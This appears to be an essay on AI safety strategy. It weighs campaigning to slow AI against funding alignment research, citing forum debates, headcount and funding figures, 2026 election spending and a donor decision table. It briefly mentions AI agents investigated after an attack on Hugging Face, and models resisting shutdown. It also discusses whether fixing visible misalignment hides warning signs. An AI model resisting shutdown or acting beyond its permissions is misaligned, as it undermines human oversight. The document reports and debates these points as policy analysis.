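- A year's delay gives everyone in the field another year. This includes the best researchers, who they thought might be more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one.
- Some measures buy time near the end, when there are more researchers and they have AI assistants. They guessed that a year with such assistants might be worth 5 to 10 ordinary years.
- Many people are better suited to this work than to alignment research, which needs original ideas and a tolerance for being confused for long periods.
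- The work has side benefits, such as more trust between companies and more willingness to pay for safety.

In a rough calculation that they were still revising, an hour spent buying time produced the equivalent of 1.5 to 5 hours of research.

"Buying time" used to mean something slightly different. *Ways to buy time*, a follow-up by Larsen and colleagues, mostly recommended talking to AI researchers, demonstrating that models misbehave, finding flaws in popular alignment proposals, and promoting safety standards inside companies. They said they had little experience of work involving governments. They hoped that evaluations would alarm several companies enough to slow down, perhaps by years. One project they praised, led by Beth Barnes, became the evaluator METR. Its tests have taught the public a great deal about AI, but the leading companies have not slowed down by anything close to years.

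Larsen thought the strongest objection was that slowing the more careful companies might let a less careful one get ahead. Larsen's best guess was that the careful companies led by more than six months. Larsen was willing to accept some extra danger from careless developers, thinking that most of the risk came from having no solution to alignment at all.

Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, criticised the proposal more broadly in a comment. He thought buying time was one of the best things he personally could do, but was terrified of thousands of people attempting it. He expected a community organised around political campaigning to stop thinking honestly. He also thought that warning people how powerful AI would be might draw them into building it, and that vague public concern might turn into a fight over who controls the technology.

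Another commenter asked why the community couldn't sacrifice a little integrity to win political power. The commenter argued that the world was at stake and the community could be honest again later. Habryka replied that people who trade away some of their good judgement care less about keeping the rest. The question is fairly good evidence for his worry. Grace, writing in November 2026, was much less worried about campaigning. She thinks some people wrongly treat the public as a "wild and crazy god" that nobody should wake.

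### A hundred to one

Linch Zhang objected to the proposal because of the relative size of the two fields. The last estimate Zhang had heard was about 300 alignment researchers, and Zhang guessed that 30,000 people were advancing AI's capabilities. At that ratio, Zhang reasoned, slowing the field would be about 100 times harder per person, so someone would have to be about 100 times better at buying time than at alignment research to justify switching. Zhang also had an intuition that agreed with the proposal, and asked how to reconcile the two.

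One reply was that only about 30 people were at the frontier of alignment and perhaps 3,000 at the frontier of capabilities. There are still 100 capabilities researchers for each alignment researcher, but this changes who should switch. The other 270 alignment researchers would give up less by leaving alignment research, and each would have to influence only about 11 people at the frontier of capabilities.

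A second reply held that the number of opponents was irrelevant. The total amount of alignment research is

number of researchers × work each does per year × years available

If one of 300 researchers leaves, the workforce shrinks by a third of 1%. To break even, that person has to increase the years available by the same proportion, or about 1.2 days for each year spent on the attempt. That sounds much easier than being 100 times better at something.

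But the two calculations agree, because 30,000 people do about 100 person-years of work in 1.2 days. Delaying AI by that long through persuading researchers one at a time would mean getting about 100 of them to stop for a year. Zhang's figure is a fair estimate of how hard that is. It is less relevant to a law or a treaty, which can delay everyone at once. *Ways to buy time* mostly recommended persuading individual researchers, so the objection was stronger against its 2022 proposal than it would be against a campaign for a treaty.

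Another participant defended the estimate by pointing to people's interests. Companies would gladly use a cheap way to align AI, but people whose jobs depend on AI would resist a request to stop developing it, and their numbers increase as the industry grows. The reply was that a larger industry also gives a good argument more people to reach and makes a successful rule more valuable.

All of these figures date from 2022. A 2025 count found about 600 technical safety workers, which would cut the break-even delay to about 15 hours. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies have 5,000 technical staff, or about 8 for every safety worker. The ratio is this low mainly because MIRI's count is much narrower than Zhang's 30,000. Headcounts are also less informative now that AI does a growing share of both safety and capabilities work.

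### Research, campaigning or both

In *Safety-concerned EAs should prioritize AI governance over alignment*, the forum user sammyboiz went further than Larsen and colleagues and urged effective altruists (EAs), who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, to campaign for a pause or a treaty. Sammyboiz argued that much alignment research also makes AI more capable, that outsiders can't study the best models, and that a company might ignore a good safeguard because it takes time and money.

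One commenter answered that alignment was turning out easier than expected, since language models of the time generally did what users meant and didn't resist being switched off. The attack on Hugging Face has since made this harder to believe. The commenter's other point, that people who agree to fund governance still have to decide which kind, remains more convincing. If alignment is very hard, the most important work is ensuring that governments can delay AI. If alignment is easy, it is more important to keep aligned systems away from criminals and prevent them from starting a war.

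In 2025 another advocate made a narrower case on LessWrong that didn't criticize technical research. The advocate argued that more of the money for governance work should go to persuading governments to act, rather than to studying what they should do. A critic replied that companies want safe AI anyway, since it sells better and "shareholder value is zero if the shareholders are all extinct". For that reason, the critic said, many people thought it was better to fund a cheap alignment method than to try to out-lobby an industry that would soon be raising hundreds of billions of dollars. The advocate agreed that companies would adopt most good technical ideas quickly, and the critic, after reading more of the argument, agreed with the advocate about governance work.

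They may have agreed too easily about companies. A company will probably adopt a method that takes almost no time or money, but it is less likely to adopt one that takes six months when a rival is three months behind. The critic was right, though, that campaigners and researchers have different skills. A good mathematician may be a terrible lobbyist, even though a donor can quickly move money from research to campaigning.

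*The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* calls the strategy of the campaign to slow AI "hopelessly confused" because campaigners assume that a slowdown will necessarily make developers more careful. Slower companies could indeed be just as careless. This is a good reason to combine a slowdown with safety requirements, but it doesn't show that extra time is useless.

Carlsmith supports a large effort to restrain AI, but disagrees with people who want the safety community to give up on technical progress and campaign almost exclusively for restraint. He thinks technical work is extremely worthwhile even if alignment is hard, especially work on making AIs safe enough to do alignment research themselves. *Should you increase AI alignment funding, or increase AI regulation?* gives what it calls a "boring answer", that the two goals hardly conflict and the community can do both.

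That answer doesn't help someone decide where the next million dollars should go. Alexander argues more specifically that funding public awareness, educating politicians and developing verification technology improves the chance of a global pause. Plan C benefits from keeping careful companies in the lead, making sure they will use that lead to work on safety, and giving them good alignment teams. Better alignment teams would also help in a global pause, but a company's lead would matter much less.

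Herd and cousin_it discussed the same question on November 28, 2026. The details here come from Barlark's *Two Authors Debated Alignment Versus Slowdown and Then Agreed on Several Points* (2026), a satirical summary that an AI wrote, so they may not be fully reliable. According to Barlark, cousin_it thought people undervalued activism to slow AI and wanted to move some money to it. One argument was that Ralph Nader, the American consumer campaigner, made cars safer without working on car technology. Herd thought the answer depended on the project, and the post links to a spreadsheet where readers can enter their own estimates.

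The exchange also considers whether alignment research can do harm by hiding evidence of misalignment. If researchers fix every visible fault, the public sees fewer warning signs and has less reason to demand caution. But leaving the faults alone until the last minute would be reckless, because no one could see how close the danger was. The post suggests that, ideally, fewer than 5% of alignment staff at AI companies would resign in public, along with a larger share of capabilities staff. If everyone who was worried left, only optimists would remain. Both writers ended up wanting more of both kinds of work.

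### Where the people and money are

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical safety, compared with 300 and 100 in the same author's estimate for 2022. The technical figure covers alignment, security, interpretability and evaluations. The non-technical figure covers 49 organisations and doesn't separate policy and governance work from advocacy. A commenter on the analysis pointed to a huge social science literature on governing AI.

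The growth in non-technical work may be smaller than it looks. A rise from 100 to 500 in three years is about 71% a year, but the analysis also fits a trend of about 30% a year to its data. At 30%, there would have been about 230 people in 2022, so the earlier estimate of 100 probably missed many of them.

The field's headcount is now close to the even split that Larsen and colleagues wanted, but that doesn't mean the field followed their advice. Much of what they called buying time was technical work, such as evaluations, and many people in governance are trying to build permanent institutions instead of delaying anything.

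Research funding is harder to divide between the two views. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder of AI safety, reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (attracting and training people) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to exceed $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, more than in all of 2025. The funder gave away over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, so this work made up at most 35% of the total.

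These figures cover one funder's commitments, some of which may pay for several years of work. They have no category for governance or advocacy, and they exclude whatever AI companies and government institutes spend on safety themselves.

The clearest figures for political spending come from the 2026 American elections. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that AI safety groups and individual donors spent $48 million on Democratic and Republican races by mid-October. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) gives a total of $44.4 million up to November 6 for AI safety groups and a separate faction, "AI populists", compared with $27.9 million for groups that favour faster AI development. Gage's figures cover only independent expenditures, which is money that groups spend for or against candidates without coordinating with a campaign. The $48 million and $44.4 million totals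 probably overlap heavily, so they can't simply be added together. Neither includes spending on lobbying, public education or protests.

The industry didn't outspend its opponents, though the critic of 2025 might have expected it to. Leading the Future, the main group opposing regulation, started with more than $100 million but reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). By Gage's count, two AI populist groups opposed 11 candidates, and all 11 lost. Some might have lost anyway, and winning elections is still far from passing a law. But political money seems to achieve more than many people in 2022 assumed. The $48 million is also less than 4% of what Coefficient Giving committed or expected to commit to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025 and 2026.

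Much of this money depends on the success of the AI industry. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the chief executive of Coefficient Giving expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes if Anthropic and OpenAI both list their shares. Anthropic has since listed. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One commenter on a draft reported that Claude put the chance at 10%, but the commenter would have guessed higher.

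A successful campaign for a pause might itself cause such a fall, costing many of its donors much of their money. Another of Chen's commenters suggested that this might be fine, because safety funding would be worth much less in that world. That may be true for alignment research if dangerous AI is then further away. On the institutions view, the loss would matter more, because inspectors and auditors would need salaries for decades. Stan notes that Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in after the Hugging Face attack to help investigate its agents, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. A permanent watchdog would be safer with public funding or a compulsory levy than with grants from people whose wealth comes from AI.

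### How three beliefs change a donor's choice

Suppose a donor can use $100 million in one of three ways: to make alignment research 25% faster, to campaign for an agreement that delays dangerous AI by 10 years, or to build institutions against misuse. The donor thinks alignment needs six more years of research at the present pace, but dangerous AI will arrive in five. The campaign would raise the chance of an agreement from 10% to 15%. These numbers are invented.

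| What the donor believes | Result of funding research | Result of funding the campaign | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting beliefs | Research takes 4.8 years and finishes in time | The chance of finishing in time rises from 10% to 15% | Research |
| Alignment needs 12 years | Research takes 9.6 years, too long without an agreement | The chance rises from 10% to 15% | Campaign |
| Dangerous AI arrives in 3 years | Research takes 4.8 years, too long without an agreement | The chance rises from 10% to 15% | Campaign |
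| Alignment needs 12 years and no agreement is possible | Research finishes too late | No effect | A long shot at making research 2.4 times as fast |
| Alignment needs 3 years | Research would have finished in time anyway | Little benefit | Institutions |

The chance of an agreement affects the choice only when research would otherwise finish too late. If the donor keeps the starting beliefs about research but decides a treaty is impossible, funding research is still best.

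The second row resembles MIRI's reasoning. *Seth Herd's Shortform* describes MIRI's leaders as putting the chance of doom at about 99%. Herd points out that nearly everyone else who thinks seriously about the risk gives a lower figure, including Rohin Shah and Paul Christiano, who have both studied the arguments for a long time. Someone who shares these lower estimates could reasonably put much more money into alignment without thinking MIRI's logic was mistaken.

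Real donors have a range of estimates for each belief. Someone who thinks alignment might take anywhere from 3 to 12 years has a reason to fund all three kinds of work, particularly if the first few million dollars in each does more good than the next few. Such a donor would also gain a lot from finding out which row is closest to the truth. According to Barlark, this is close to Herd's own top priority of working out whether today's alignment results predict anything about superhuman systems.
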